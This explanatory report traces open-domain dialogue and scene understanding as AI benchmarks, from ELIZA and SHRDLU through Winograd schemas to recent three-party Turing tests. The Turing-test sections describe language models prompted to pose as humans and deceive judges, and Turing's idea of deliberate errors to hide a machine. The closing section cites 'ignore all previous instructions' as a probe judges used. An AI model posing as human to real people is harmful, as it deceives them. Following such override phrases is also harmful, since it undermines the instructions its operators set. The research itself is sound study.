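# Open-domain dialogue and robust scene understanding as benchmarks for near-term AI progress

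## The two milestones and the terms needed to discuss them

Open-domain dialogue is conversation on any topic the other party raises, with no fixed task or script. Scene understanding is the ability to work out from images or video what is where, what is happening, why, and what is likely to happen next. Researchers in artificial intelligence have worked towards both since the 1960s, and have often taken progress on them as a sign of progress in the field. Some called the two problems AI-complete, meaning that only a system with general, human-level intelligence could solve them. A system is robust to the extent that it still performs well when inputs are unusual, degraded or chosen to cause failure, such as a photograph taken at dusk or an image of a road with a sofa lying across it.

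### Two kinds of dialogue

Researchers who build conversational programs usually divide them into open-domain and task-oriented systems, as Yi, Ouyang and colleagues do in *A Survey on Recent Advances in LLM-Based Multi-turn Dialogue Systems* (2024). A task-oriented system does one defined job, such as booking a restaurant table. The booking requires a day, a time, a number of guests and a name, so the program can keep track of these four details, ask for any that are missing, and stop once the booking is made. The result is easy to check because the restaurant either has the right booking or doesn't.

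Suppose the same person mentions that her cat has died, asks whether the Egyptians really mummified cats, and then wonders whether to take the day off work. No form covers this conversation. The history question has a factual answer, but the other two remarks call for tact and some sense of her situation, and she will expect the program's replies to take the cat's death into account ten minutes later. The conversation has no defined end, and two sensible judges could disagree about how well it went.

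Openness is also hard to test. Skantze and Doğruöz (2023), in *The Open-domain Paradox for Chatbots*, argue that telling people to "just chat about anything" produces a very narrow form of dialogue. They reason that human conversation depends on common ground, including a shared idea of what the two parties are doing together, and that the instruction removes it. If they are right, a test can be called open-domain and still sample very little of what people talk about.

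Large language models have blurred the line between task-oriented and open-domain dialogue, because one model can now both book a table and chat about a cat. *Spoken Conversational Agents with Large Language Models* (2025), a tutorial for researchers, covers efforts to unify the two. The distinction still matters for measurement, since a high score on booking tasks is weak evidence of general conversational ability.

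### One photograph, three reports

*The state of Computer Vision and AI* (Karpathy, 2012) uses a photograph to show how much "seeing" can involve. Several people in suits stand in a hallway with mirrors, and one man is weighing himself. Behind him, Barack Obama, then the US president, has put a foot on the edge of the scale, and people in the background are laughing.

A recognition system would label the objects as person, suit, mirror and scale. A more elaborate system would draw a box around each object. Even this is harder than it sounds, because the scale takes up only a few white pixels and some of the "people" are reflections.

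A description states how the named people and objects relate to each other, for example "a man stands on a scale in a hallway while another man behind him rests a foot on it." This description is accurate, but a reader might still not know why anyone is laughing.

The viewer has to infer the rest. The foot presses on the scale, so the reading will be too high. The man being weighed cannot see the foot. People tend to be self-conscious about their weight, so in a few seconds he will be puzzled, and the onlookers are amused because they expect this. It is funnier because the prankster is the president. Karpathy argued that almost none of this is in the pixels. These inferences depend on knowledge of physics, instruments and other people's minds. The standard tests in 2012 required labels and boxes, and Karpathy concluded that the field was "very, very far" from real understanding. That judgement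 was about the systems of 2012, but his breakdown of the task is still valid.

Ten years later, Li and Krishna (2022) made a similar distinction with plainer examples in *Searching for Computer Vision North Stars*. A five-year-old can guess that a man opening a refrigerator is probably hungry. Naming the man and the refrigerator is a separate ability, which computers acquired first.

### Benchmarks, milestones, forecasting questions and demonstrations

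People often confuse four kinds of evidence or claim when they argue about AI progress. One simple ability, naming the object in a photograph, is enough to show how they differ.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems over time. The best-known benchmark for object naming is ImageNet. Li and Krishna write that their team collected fifteen million images from the internet and hired about fifty thousand online workers to sort them into 21,841 categories. In a yearly contest from 2010 to 2017, entrants all trained their programs on the same part of the collection and then used them to label new images. By the end, the best accuracy was 97.3 per cent. The human baseline, the score people get on the same items under stated conditions, was about 95 per cent.

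A milestone is a named achievement that people take as a sign of wider progress, such as computers recognising objects as well as people do. Li and Krishna call such goals north stars. A high ImageNet score is evidence that computers have reached this milestone, but not proof. Each ImageNet picture contains just one object, whereas most real scenes contain several. A change too small for a person to notice can also make a model trained on ImageNet mislabel a picture completely, for example by calling a panda a bathtub. Because photos of wolves often include snow, a model may learn to label snow as "wolf". This link between wolves and snow is a shortcut, a regularity in a test that lets a system score well without the ability being tested.

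A forecasting question attaches a date and written resolution criteria to a claim, so that different people can later agree on whether it came true. An example is "Will any entry in the ImageNet contest exceed 95 per cent accuracy before 2016?", which anyone could settle by looking up the results. The drawback of such precise criteria is that a forecaster can be right about the number but wrong about the ability it is meant to measure, or the reverse.

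A demonstration shows the ability on one occasion. For example, an engineer might carry a phone through a stranger's kitchen while an app names the kettle, the colander and the dog. Audiences find this persuasive if nobody prepared the kitchen in advance. But an error rate can't be estimated from one tour, and the person staging the demonstration chooses which tours to show.

Conversation is the more vaguely defined of the two milestones. *On "solving language"*, a 2016 essay by a researcher then at OpenAI, criticized colleagues for treating language as a step toward general AI without being able to say what solving it would mean. As a practical criterion, the essay proposed that an agent has solved language when it can enter any real-world setting and make the people there more productive by talking with them. Few benchmarks at the time measured anything close to that.

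### ELIZA, the Summer Vision Project and SHRDLU

Both ambitions took an early and recognisable form at one university, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), within a few years of each other.

ELIZA, often called the first chatbot, imitated a psychotherapist in typed conversations. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) explains how the program works, with the stated aim of dispelling the magic. The program scans the user's sentence for keywords, which may be ranked, and selects the highest-ranking one. It then tries the templates attached to that keyword until one fits, and fills a stock reply with pieces of the user's sentence. For example, "It seems that you hate me" fits the template "anything, *you*, anything, *me*", and the matching reply rule turns it into "What makes you think I hate you". If the program finds no keyword, it prints a generic reply such as "Please go on" or returns to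 an earlier remark. It never uses the meaning of "hate". *Five Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (Winograd, 1974) illustrates this lack of understanding with the input "I am therefore I think", to which the program responds by asking how long you have been therefore you think.

ELIZA was convincing largely because it played a therapist. When a psychiatrist hears about a boat trip and says "Tell me about boats," the patient assumes the question has a purpose, not that the psychiatrist knows nothing about boats. Weizenbaum reported that some subjects were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. He called this a striking form of Turing's test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone, but he did not take it as evidence of understanding. For him, the crucial test was whether a listener can draw valid conclusions from what it is told, and ELIZA discarded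 nearly everything it was told. Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, argues that Weizenbaum intended ELIZA as a platform for studying how people interpret and misinterpret a machine, not as a chatbot, and that its fame obscured this purpose.

In July of the same year Seymour Papert, also at MIT, circulated a plan for the students working there over the summer. *The Summer Vision Project* (Papert, 1966) proposed building "a significant part of a visual system", a more modest goal than in the story of hubris people often tell, in which MIT meant to solve vision by September. The plan divided the work so that each student could write a piece independently. The system would first split a camera picture into likely objects, likely background and "chaos", then describe the shape and surface of each region, and finally name objects by matching them against a stored vocabulary. In July it was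 to handle non-overlapping balls, bricks and cylinders on a plain background. In August it was to handle cigarette packs with writing on them, then tools and cups.

That was still decades too optimistic. In the university lecture slides *Intro to Image Understanding*, Fidler asks why thousands of researchers could not finish the project in fifty summers. But the goal was only recognition. Even if the students had finished everything on the list, the program could have named a cup but not explained why someone was throwing it.

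Papert later supervised the doctoral thesis that combined the two ambitions, Winograd's *Procedures as a representation for data in a computer program* (1970). Its program, SHRDLU, conversed in typed English about toy blocks on a table, which a simulated robot arm moved on a screen. Told to grasp "the pyramid" when there were three, it replied that it did not know which one was meant. The command "put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" has two readings, and SHRDLU picked the right one because the other did not fit the positions of the objects. If the user kept asking why it had moved an object, it gave the immediate purpose, then the purpose behind that, and eventually "because you asked me to".

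By Weizenbaum's standard, SHRDLU had a kind of understanding, since it drew conclusions from what it was told and acted on them. But it had no camera and received the scene as a list of stored facts, such as that a certain object was a red block, so it never faced the part of the problem that Papert's students had struggled with. It could also discuss only the objects on its table. Winograd acknowledged this trade-off, explaining that understanding language takes deep knowledge of the subject and that no one could build in everything a newspaper reader knows. He therefore gave the program deep knowledge of only "a tiny bit of the world." ELIZA had made the opposite choice, accepting any topic without understanding any of them.

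### The Electronic Frontier Foundation's list

Half a century later, people who wanted to measure AI still used the same two abilities. In 2017 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, began collecting results from across the field in one public document. It wanted to know the ratio of hype to real progress and, as it wrote in the launch announcement, which types of AI it needed to start engaging with on legal, political and safety fronts.

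*Measuring the Progress of AI Research* (Eckersley and Nasser, 2017) is organised into problems, metrics and measurements. A problem is an ability worth having, a metric is one way of testing it, and a measurement is a particular system's score on a particular date. Conversation is listed as "the classic AI progress measure!" Its metric came from the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest whose organisers rated each answer as plausible, semi-plausible or implausible. The questions had to change every year, so the scores could not properly serve a benchmark's main purpose, which is comparison over time.

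For vision, the document tracked image classification separately from image comprehension, a distinction Karpathy had earlier drawn with a joke. It defined comprehension as understanding events, relationships and context as well as objects, and measured it with sets of questions about photographs, a format known as visual question answering.

EFF stopped updating the list after 2017, but one entry now looks prescient. Under "generalisation", Eckersley and Nasser set the target of solving every other solved problem in the document with a single system, and marked it unsolved. At the time, each score generally came from a specialised program. Today the same system very often both holds conversations and answers questions about photographs.

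### How a language model replies, and how it takes in an image

A large language model is a program that predicts text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The surrounding software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. A two-hundred-word reply takes a few hundred such steps. The input at each step includes the conversation so far, up to some maximum length, so the model can refer back to things mentioned earlier.

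Predicting the next word well can be hard. Eckersley and Nasser reproduce an example from a test called LAMBADA. A woman assures a man with a cigarette that he can do it, and that he just has to click the shutter, on top. He nods, throws the cigarette away and takes the ___. The missing word is "camera", which has not appeared anywhere in the passage. Grammar alone would also allow "bus" or "blame", so to get it right, a system needs some understanding of what the two people are doing.

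The model's predictions depend on billions of numbers set during training, whereas Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA's rules by hand. A training algorithm runs the model on enormous quantities of text, compares its predictions with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the numbers slightly to make that token more probable. The resulting model can continue any document but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further on examples of good replies and on ratings of its own replies. Many recent models also learn to write out intermediate reasoning before answering, using the same token-by-token process.

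A vision-language model takes images or video along with text, and answers in text. To a computer, Li and Krishna write, a digital image is only a two-dimensional array of numbers recording colour and brightness. In a common design, software cuts the image into small square patches, and a separate network, the image encoder, converts them into lists of numbers that partly capture what each patch shows and how it relates to its neighbours. Another component converts these lists into the format the language model uses internally for tokens. The model then processes them like extra words placed before the question and predicts its answer in the usual way. For video, the software typically uses only a sample of the frames. The model is trained on large numbers of images paired with text, many of them from the web, so that the numbers for a patch of fur affect the probability of the word "dog".

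This arrangement can go wrong in two places. The encoder may lose a detail, such as a bathroom scale a few pixels high, before the language model can reason about it. The language model may also produce the right answer without using the image. Asked what colour the banana is, it will probably answer "yellow" even if it receives no image. Testers check for this by withholding the image and recording the system's score, called the blind baseline.

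## The argument that conversation and vision require general intelligence

Researchers expected conversation and vision to be hard because they thought neither could be separated from the rest of intelligence. Their argument runs as follows:

1. In open-domain conversation, the other party may raise any subject.
2. Making sense of a scene can draw on anything a person knows about physics, intentions and social life.
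3. No finite stock of tricks can deal with an unlimited range of inputs.
4. So a system that succeeds at either conversation or vision has general intelligence.

The conclusion also depends on the assumption that there is nothing between a collection of tricks and general intelligence. Much of the later dispute is about whether that is true.

The AI researcher Fanya Montalvo coined the term "AI-complete" in the 1980s by analogy with "NP-complete". A fast method for solving any one NP-complete problem would yield a fast method for all the others. Erik Mueller made a similar claim about artificial intelligence in a 1987 doctoral thesis on daydreaming, writing that whoever could solve one problem in the field could solve all the others. In 1991 the term entered the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang. A 1993 version of the entry, *AI-complete*, gives two examples: building a system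 that can see as well as a human, and building one that can understand and speak a language as well as a human. It adds that the two problems may look modular, but that every attempt to solve them had failed because of the amount of context and "intelligence" they seemed to need.

The analogy with NP-completeness was loose. Mathematicians show that a problem is NP-complete by giving a method for turning other problems into it, and nobody had such a method for vision. Conversation fits the analogy better, because a partner can raise any problem that can be put into words, such as a chess position or a legal dispute. But this shows only that perfect conversation is as hard as all of those problems, not how much intelligence an ordinary good conversation takes.

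### A pronoun that seemed to need common sense

The computer scientist Hector Levesque tried to turn the argument into a test. He based it on a sentence that Winograd, SHRDLU's author, published in 1972: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Readers take "they" to mean the councilmen, or the demonstrators if "feared" is replaced with "advocated". Grammar cannot explain the difference, because the two sentences have the same structure. Readers have to know that officials have a reason to refuse a permit if they fear violence or if the applicants call for it.

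*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) recounts the history of the test that Levesque proposed in 2010. The test consists of what he called Winograd schemas, pairs of nearly identical sentences in which changing a word or two changes what a pronoun refers to. His rules excluded any pair that a program could solve by simpler means. They ruled out "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" because pills cannot be pregnant, and a sentence about a racecar going fast because "racecar" and "fast" often occur together.

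Each question uses one sentence of a pair, chosen at random. A rule such as "pick the nearest noun" is right for one sentence and wrong for the other, so on average it scores 50 per cent, the same as guessing. People score around 95 per cent. Levesque expected the test to be easy to mark and hard to game.

Winograd schemas remained difficult for programs for several years. Six programs entered the only formal contest, in 2016, and the best scored 58 per cent on a qualifying set of 60 pronoun problems. According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), no system beat chance on the schemas themselves until 2018, when one scored 57.1 per cent. Scores then reached 72.5 per cent in May 2019 and 90.1 per cent that November.

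To build the successful systems, researchers took a language model already trained on a large body of text and trained it further on pronoun problems like those in the test. Nobody gave the systems a list of facts about permits or demonstrators. One training set, WinoGrande, contained about 44,000 problems written by online workers. To answer a question, such a system can replace the pronoun with each candidate noun and choose the version it scores as more likely. For "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large", it compares the version ending "because the trophy is too large" with the one ending "because the suitcase is too large".

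Of the 273 standard sentences, 37 are flawed because word association is enough to find the answer. In a sentence about getting "it" repaired after a tree crashes through a roof, for instance, a program can choose the roof because people rarely talk about repairing trees. A program that got all 37 right and guessed the rest would score about 57 per cent. Word association could therefore account for the 2018 result, but not for a score of 90 per cent. Kocijan and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Elazar and others, who found that scores fell significantly once they corrected for flawed items, lenient scoring and leakage from training data.

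Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who built the test with Levesque, co-wrote the paper. They concede that they were wrong to assume a machine would need common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, as people seem to. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in 2011 that engineers would find clever tricks for this narrow task without addressing the problem of understanding. The paper concludes that he was right, and that the language models of the time showed little evidence of consistent common sense. One reason it gives is that models that chose the right noun often could not choose the right explanation for it. Later attempts to explain visual jokes showed that this reason was soon out of date.

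### What it takes to see the joke

Karpathy made the corresponding case for vision with a photograph of Obama pressing his foot on a scale while another man weighs himself. He listed the inferences a viewer makes to see why the picture is funny, and nearly every one requires a different kind of knowledge.

| What the viewer works out | What the viewer has to know |
|---|---|
| Some of the people are reflections in three mirrors | How a mirror repeats a scene from another angle |
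| The man is standing on a scale, although it covers only a few white pixels | How people stand when they weigh themselves |
| Obama's foot is on the scale, not just near it in the picture | How the scene is laid out in three dimensions |
| The reading will be too high | How a scale works |
| The man has not noticed | What he can see and feel from where he stands |
| In a few seconds he will be confused | What he expects to weigh, and that people worry about their weight |
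| The people behind him are amused | That they can foresee his confusion |
| The prank is funnier because of who is playing it | How presidents usually behave |

The second row matters most for the argument. A viewer recognises the scale partly from the man's posture, so knowledge of human behaviour helps to identify the object. If this is typical, engineers cannot build a system that sees and add understanding later.

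People do not need every item on the list to understand the joke, however. Karpathy understood it even though the first item on his own list, that the people are in a hallway, was wrong. *Revisiting Karpathy's "State of Computer Vision and AI"* (Eversberg, 2024) reports that they were in a volleyball locker room at the University of Texas, where Marvin Nicholson, the president's trip director, was weighing himself.

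He also doubted that more images, video and text, with a better-tuned training procedure, would be enough, and asked where a computer would find data about how a scale works. It seemed to him "inescapable" that machines might need bodies and years of experience in the world.

In May 2022 a researcher at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tried the photograph on Flamingo, a new vision-language model with no body. Azerbayev's (2023) university lecture *Flamingo* describes how the model's developers connected an existing language model to an existing image encoder and trained the connecting parts on web pages, 1.8 billion captioned images and videos, and 27 million short captioned videos. The Decoder's *Deepmind gives a taste of Google's possible answer to ChatGPT* records Karpathy's verdict as "not exactly convincing, but cute". Some answers were wrong or imprecise, and the questions had steered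 the model heavily. Karpathy could not tell whether the model had got the joke, but he thought it was clearly on track to get it.

Flamingo was also mediocre at labelling images. *Flamingo* (2022), the paper that introduced the model, reports that in one test the largest version reached 71.7 per cent accuracy on ImageNet with sixteen examples in its prompt. The best specialised system scored 90.9 per cent. Progress towards explaining jokes evidently did not require the best object recognition available.

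Better explanations came within a year. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes a picture of chicken nuggets arranged roughly like a map of the world, with a caption marvelling at the beauty of the earth from space. GPT-4 explained that the caption sets up an expectation of something majestic and the picture shows something mundane. The Winograd test did not require free-form explanations like this one. OpenAI chose the example, however, so it does not show how often the model succeeds.

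Karpathy's photograph is now a weak test, because his essay explaining the joke step by step has been on the web since 2012 and a model may have learned the explanation as text. A better test uses new material and includes cases with no joke. *I See What You Did There* (2026) does this with visual puns. Shown two pears holding hands above the caption "We make a great pear", OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly explained the play on "pair". When the testers changed "pear" to "banana", which removes the pun, GPT-4o still offered an explanation, saying that the banana referred metaphorically to a pair that works well together. GPT-4o is well behind the models of late 2026, so this result provides little evidence about them, but it shows how a model can produce a good explanation by expecting a joke.

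### A machine that looks up every reply

People clearly draw on wide knowledge in both tasks. Whether a machine must do the same is a separate question, to which the philosopher Ned Block gave an extreme answer in 1981.

Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, first strengthened the view he meant to attack. Human judges are a poor measure of intelligence, since ELIZA fooled some of them and others might reject an intelligent machine because of its odd style. He therefore considered a definition without judges, on which conversational intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks, "whatever they may be". A familiar objection to defining mental states by behaviour is that an actor can imitate pain without feeling any. Block granted that this objection seems to fail here, because it is hard to see how a system with no intelligence could keep up a perfect imitation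 of intelligence.

His counterexample was a machine that looks up its replies in a very long list of conversations. Suppose the conversation is typed and lasts at most an hour. The number of possible conversations is then enormous but finite, and in principle a team of people could write down every one in which the machine's side is sensible. Each time the judge types a remark, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. It can talk sensibly about anything for an hour, but it only searches the list. Block concluded that the machine has no intelligence of its own, and that whatever intelligence its replies show belongs to the people who wrote the list.

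One reply to Block is that nobody could build his machine. Suppose the judge has only 1,000 sensible things to say at each turn. After 27 turns there are 10⁸¹ possible sequences of remarks, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block did not think this hurt his case, because he was arguing about what intelligence is, and his argument only needs the machine to be possible in principle.

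Block showed that a finite list of canned replies could cover any conversation of limited length, so the claim that no finite list would do is false. But such a list would be too large to build, which matters when judging real machines. The language models that Kocijan and colleagues had in mind contained about 10¹¹ parameters, far too few to store a reply for every possible conversation. They have to exploit regularities, using the same parameters for many conversations.

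That rules out Block's machine but does not establish general intelligence, because ELIZA's templates also exploited regularities, as does a physicist's theory of motion. A language model lies somewhere between the two, and the original argument relied on the assumption that nothing does.

### Chess, pronouns and learning from text

People have made a similar inference before. The roboticist Rodney Brooks recalled that early AI researchers equated intelligence with what highly educated scientists found challenging, such as chess and proving theorems. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, largely by examining about 200 million positions a second. Deep Blue could not hold a conversation or recognise a chessboard in a photograph. People need general intelligence to play chess well, but a machine could do it by a method no person could use.

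Kocijan and colleagues thought that an everyday ability, such as working out what "they" refers to, was a safer sign of general intelligence than an elite one, such as playing chess well. Nearly everyone can work out what a pronoun refers to, whereas most people are poor at chess and no less intelligent for it. Their own pronoun test was then solved by a method its designers had not expected.

Still, neither precedent refutes the original argument, which concerned tasks with an unlimited range of inputs. Chess has 64 squares and fixed rules, and a Winograd question has a fixed format and two possible answers. Defenders of the argument can accept that a narrow method may be enough for tests this narrow.

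Today's language models are a harder case for those defenders, since they can discuss almost any subject. One explanation is that a very large body of text can substitute for experience. For example, a model has never stood on a scale, but it has processed many passages about people weighing themselves. *Playing With AI* (2026), a study of language models playing the text adventure Zork, summarizes the dispute over whether this amounts to understanding. Bender and Koller hold that a model trained only on patterns in language cannot acquire meaning without some grounding in the real world. Other researchers think understanding may emerge once models are large enough.

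The AI-completeness argument has a problem whether or not a model can learn to understand language from text alone. If Bender and Koller are right that it can't, a text-only model could still converse well, so good conversation would not be proof of intelligence. If it can, its understanding may still be patchy, because people write far more about some things than others. They rarely mention, for example, that a cup behind a jug is still there. Training on images fills some of this gap, but caption writers also tend to leave out the obvious.

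### Moravec's paradox

In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement. This became known as Moravec's paradox.

Moravec explained this by evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made these skills so efficient that people use them without noticing the work involved. He estimated that abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and suggested that it feels difficult because humans have not yet mastered it. If a skill is harder to copy the longer it has been evolving, machines should become good at mathematics before they become good at perception. They should also struggle to judge what people want or know, another old skill, which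 is needed repeatedly to understand Karpathy's photograph.

The record since then fits Moravec's prediction only in part. In 1996 a theorem-proving program settled the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s, long before any program could label photographs as well as people. But programs had passed the human baseline on ImageNet by 2017, years before AI proved the much more famous theorems of 2026. *Playing With AI* lists recognising objects among the tasks that remain challenging for machines, which is out of date for ordinary photographs. The prediction fits better for everyday inference about scenes, where machines have lagged.

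In January 2026 the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan rejected the paradox in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology. He argues that nobody has tested it, that it cannot predict which problems will be hard for AI, and that it describes what AI researchers find worth working on. Tasks that are easy for both people and machines attract little research, as do tasks that look hopeless for both. That leaves the contrasts, such as a program that wins at checkers and a robot that cannot cross a room. A fair test would need a list of tasks chosen without knowing how machines did on them. Narayanan's objection is a good reason not to use the paradox for forecasting, though particular contrasts can still be real.

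### An uneven set of abilities

In 2026, AI systems proved famous theorems that had been open for decades, but the newest models still scored far below people on tests of everyday visual inference.

The claim about scenes holds up fairly well, since reading a scene does seem to require many kinds of knowledge and is still hard for machines. The claim about conversation also stands, since people do bring up any subject. But the conclusion that success at either task would show general intelligence is weakened. It assumes that a system with enough general intelligence for one demanding task would have enough for the others, an assumption Mueller made explicit. Yet the same kind of model can now discuss nearly any subject and contribute to research mathematics while misjudging a picture that a child would understand easily.

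A system can evidently do much of what people usually do in conversation without a person's ability to read a scene. A defender of the argument could reply that these models have not really succeeded at conversation, since someone could describe the contents of a kitchen, ask what would happen if the table tipped over, and perhaps get a wrong answer. That may be true, but if success means never failing on any subject, most people would not qualify either.

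## Passing as human in conversation

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a standard of conversation that ordinary people can meet. He thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to discuss, and in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* he replaced it with a party game he called the imitation game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the judge, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the judge would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

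The judge may ask about anything, which makes the game a test of open-domain dialogue. In Turing's sample dialogue, the judge asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, the sum of 34,957 and 70,764, and a chess move. The respondent takes about thirty seconds to add the numbers and gives an answer that is 100 too low. Turing explained that a machine built for the game would make such mistakes on purpose, because perfect arithmetic would give it away.

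Turing left much of the test's procedure open. Some passages seem to require the machine to pass as a woman, and others only as a human being. He predicted that by about 2000 an average judge would have at most a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes. Some contest organisers later treated this forecast as a pass mark, so a machine had to fool only 30 per cent of its judges.

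### Why a second witness makes the test harder

In a three-party Turing test, the judge chats with a human and a machine at once and says which is the human. In a two-party test, the judge chats with a single partner, or witness, and says whether it is a human or a machine. Turing described a similar two-party test in 1952, with a jury asking the questions.

In a two-party test, a judge inclined to believe everyone would call every machine human, giving the machines perfect scores. In a three-party test, the judge has to choose which witness is human, so a tendency to trust favours neither. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, add that the judge can compare the machine with an actual person, not just with an idea of how people talk.

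Jones and Bergen's earlier paper, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2025), shows how hard two-party scores are to interpret. Judges took GPT-4 for a person in 54 per cent of their five-minute chats with it, but recognised real people as human only 67 per cent of the time. GPT-4 therefore passed if the standard is chance, but not if it is the rate for real people.

Companies still use the two-party design. In *首次通过“视频图灵测试”，新AI模型在视频对话中的表现几可乱真*, an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, 张 (2026) reports figures from Tavus, a San Francisco company that makes AI video characters. After a one-minute video call with its model Griffin-Lite, 26 of 54 people (48 per cent) thought they had spoken to a person, compared with 2.4 per cent for the company's previous system. The improvement is large, but it is hard to say how close the new model comes to passing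 without knowing how often real people are judged human on the same kind of call.

### The Loebner Prize and Eugene Goostman

For most of the test's history, few programs came close to passing in either design. The Loebner Prize contest ran from 1991 to 2019. Its organisers gave a bronze medal to the most human-seeming program of the year, but nobody ever won the larger prizes they reserved for a program that judges could not tell from a person.

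In June 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman persuaded a third of the 30 judges at an event in London that it was human. The organisers, from the University of Reading, announced that it had passed the Turing test because it had exceeded the 30 per cent mark. The chatbot's developers had presented it as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, so judges were ready to excuse poor English and gaps in its knowledge. ELIZA's role as a therapist had similarly lowered expectations.

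### Jones and Bergen's five-minute games

Jones and Bergen released the first results of their three-party test as a preprint in March 2025, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published an extended version in May 2026. They recruited 126 psychology students (average age 21) at the University of California San Diego, who received course credit, and 158 people (average age 39) through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

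Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness. The judge saw two chats side by side and had up to five minutes to decide. Software delayed the machine's replies according to the length of the messages, so that speed alone would not expose it. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained. The median conversation had eight messages, so a typical judge sent about four to each witness.

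The machine was OpenAI's GPT-4.5 or GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.1, or a version of ELIZA, a program from the 1960s. ELIZA served as a control. If judges could not tell even ELIZA from a human, their failure to do so with GPT-4.5 would show only that they were not trying or that the format was useless.

Jones and Bergen gave the language models one of two prompts. In the plain prompt, they told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge it was human. In the persona prompt, they also told it to play a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Both prompts included recent news and facts that the human participants would know, such as the pay on Prolific or the current list of psychology courses. They chose the persona prompt as the best of five they had tried on seven models in a preliminary study.

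The win rate is the share of three-party games in which the judge picks the machine as the human.

| Machine | Win rate with students | Win rate with Prolific workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, plain prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, plain prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
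| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

GPT-4.5 won 74 of 107 games with students and 111 of 147 with Prolific workers, for a total of 185 wins in 254 games, or 72.8 per cent. If every judge had tossed a coin, the expected number of wins would be 127, with a standard deviation of about 8, so 185 is far more than luck would produce.

Jones and Bergen explain the apparent paradox that a machine could be more convincing as a human than a real person. In their account, a judge compares the witnesses with a mental picture of how people write and another of how AI writes, then picks whichever witness fits the first better. A real person who is terse or formal can therefore lose. The model also had the advantage of being told to play a slangy, introverted 19-year-old, while nobody told the human witnesses how to seem human. Jones and Bergen suggest that the people might have done as well as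 the model with the same instructions.

The prompt made more difference than the choice of model. With the plain prompt, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. In *AI can seem more human than real humans*, UC San Diego's announcement of the study, Bergen said that the models could act human but were perhaps less able to work out how to do so on their own. One could object that the researchers passed the test on the model's behalf by writing its persona. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs some instructions, and that a language model with no prompt would fail trivially, because it would admit to being an AI.

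### Passing by failing to find a difference

Under the usual rule, a machine passes if judges cannot reliably tell it from a person. Researchers applying this rule have to count the lack of a statistically significant difference as a success for the machine. This is awkward because a small or careless study will also fail to find a difference, and a machine can pass more easily in a smaller study.

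In games with students, Llama with the persona prompt won 49 of 108, or 45 per cent. That is not significantly below half, but it is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 36 to 55 per cent. At the low end, judges would pick the real person nearly two times in three, so few people would call Llama indistinguishable from a human.

Judges identified the human in 77 per cent of games against ELIZA, so they were paying attention and the test could detect a large difference, though it might still have missed a modest one. This limitation does not affect GPT-4.5's result, because judges chose it as the human significantly more often than chance.

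A machine that wins 73 per cent of the time can be distinguished from a person, so a purist might call this a failure too. Jones and Bergen answer that people also vary. If two humans competed as witnesses, one would often be more convincing, and nobody would conclude that the winner was not human.

### Fifteen minutes with GPT-5

Because five minutes is short, the version published in 2026 adds a longer test. Jones and Bergen recruited 205 more people through Prolific and fixed every game at fifteen minutes. The median conversation grew from 8 messages to 22. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they replaced it with GPT-5, using the same persona prompt.

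GPT-5 won 89 of 150 games (59 per cent), which was just above chance after correcting for multiple hypothesis tests. Llama won 84 of 151 (56 per cent) and ELIZA won 16 of 95 (17 per cent). Llama's result is more informative than its earlier one with students. It is compatible with true win rates from about 48 to 64 per cent, and even at the lowest of these, judges would be right only about 52 per cent of the time.

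Extra time may still have helped the judges a little. Llama's win rate with Prolific workers was 65 per cent in the short games and 56 per cent in the long ones, a drop that could easily be due to chance. Within the short games, though, judges did significantly better against Llama when the conversation lasted longer. Comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4.5 can't isolate the effect of extra time, because both the model and the time limit changed.

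### Which questions exposed the machines

Most judges made small talk. They asked about the witness's day, job or other personal details in 61 per cent of the five-minute games, and about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half. Only 12 per cent of games included questions about knowledge and reasoning, the kind Turing had imagined.

The judges who did best said something strange, such as a string of random letters, or tried a standard trick for overriding a chatbot's instructions, such as "ignore all previous instructions". Few judges tried either, and those who did may have been better judges anyway. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful. Jones and Bergen point out that people have written a great deal about being in love or feeling the wind on their faces, so a language model has plenty of text to imitate.

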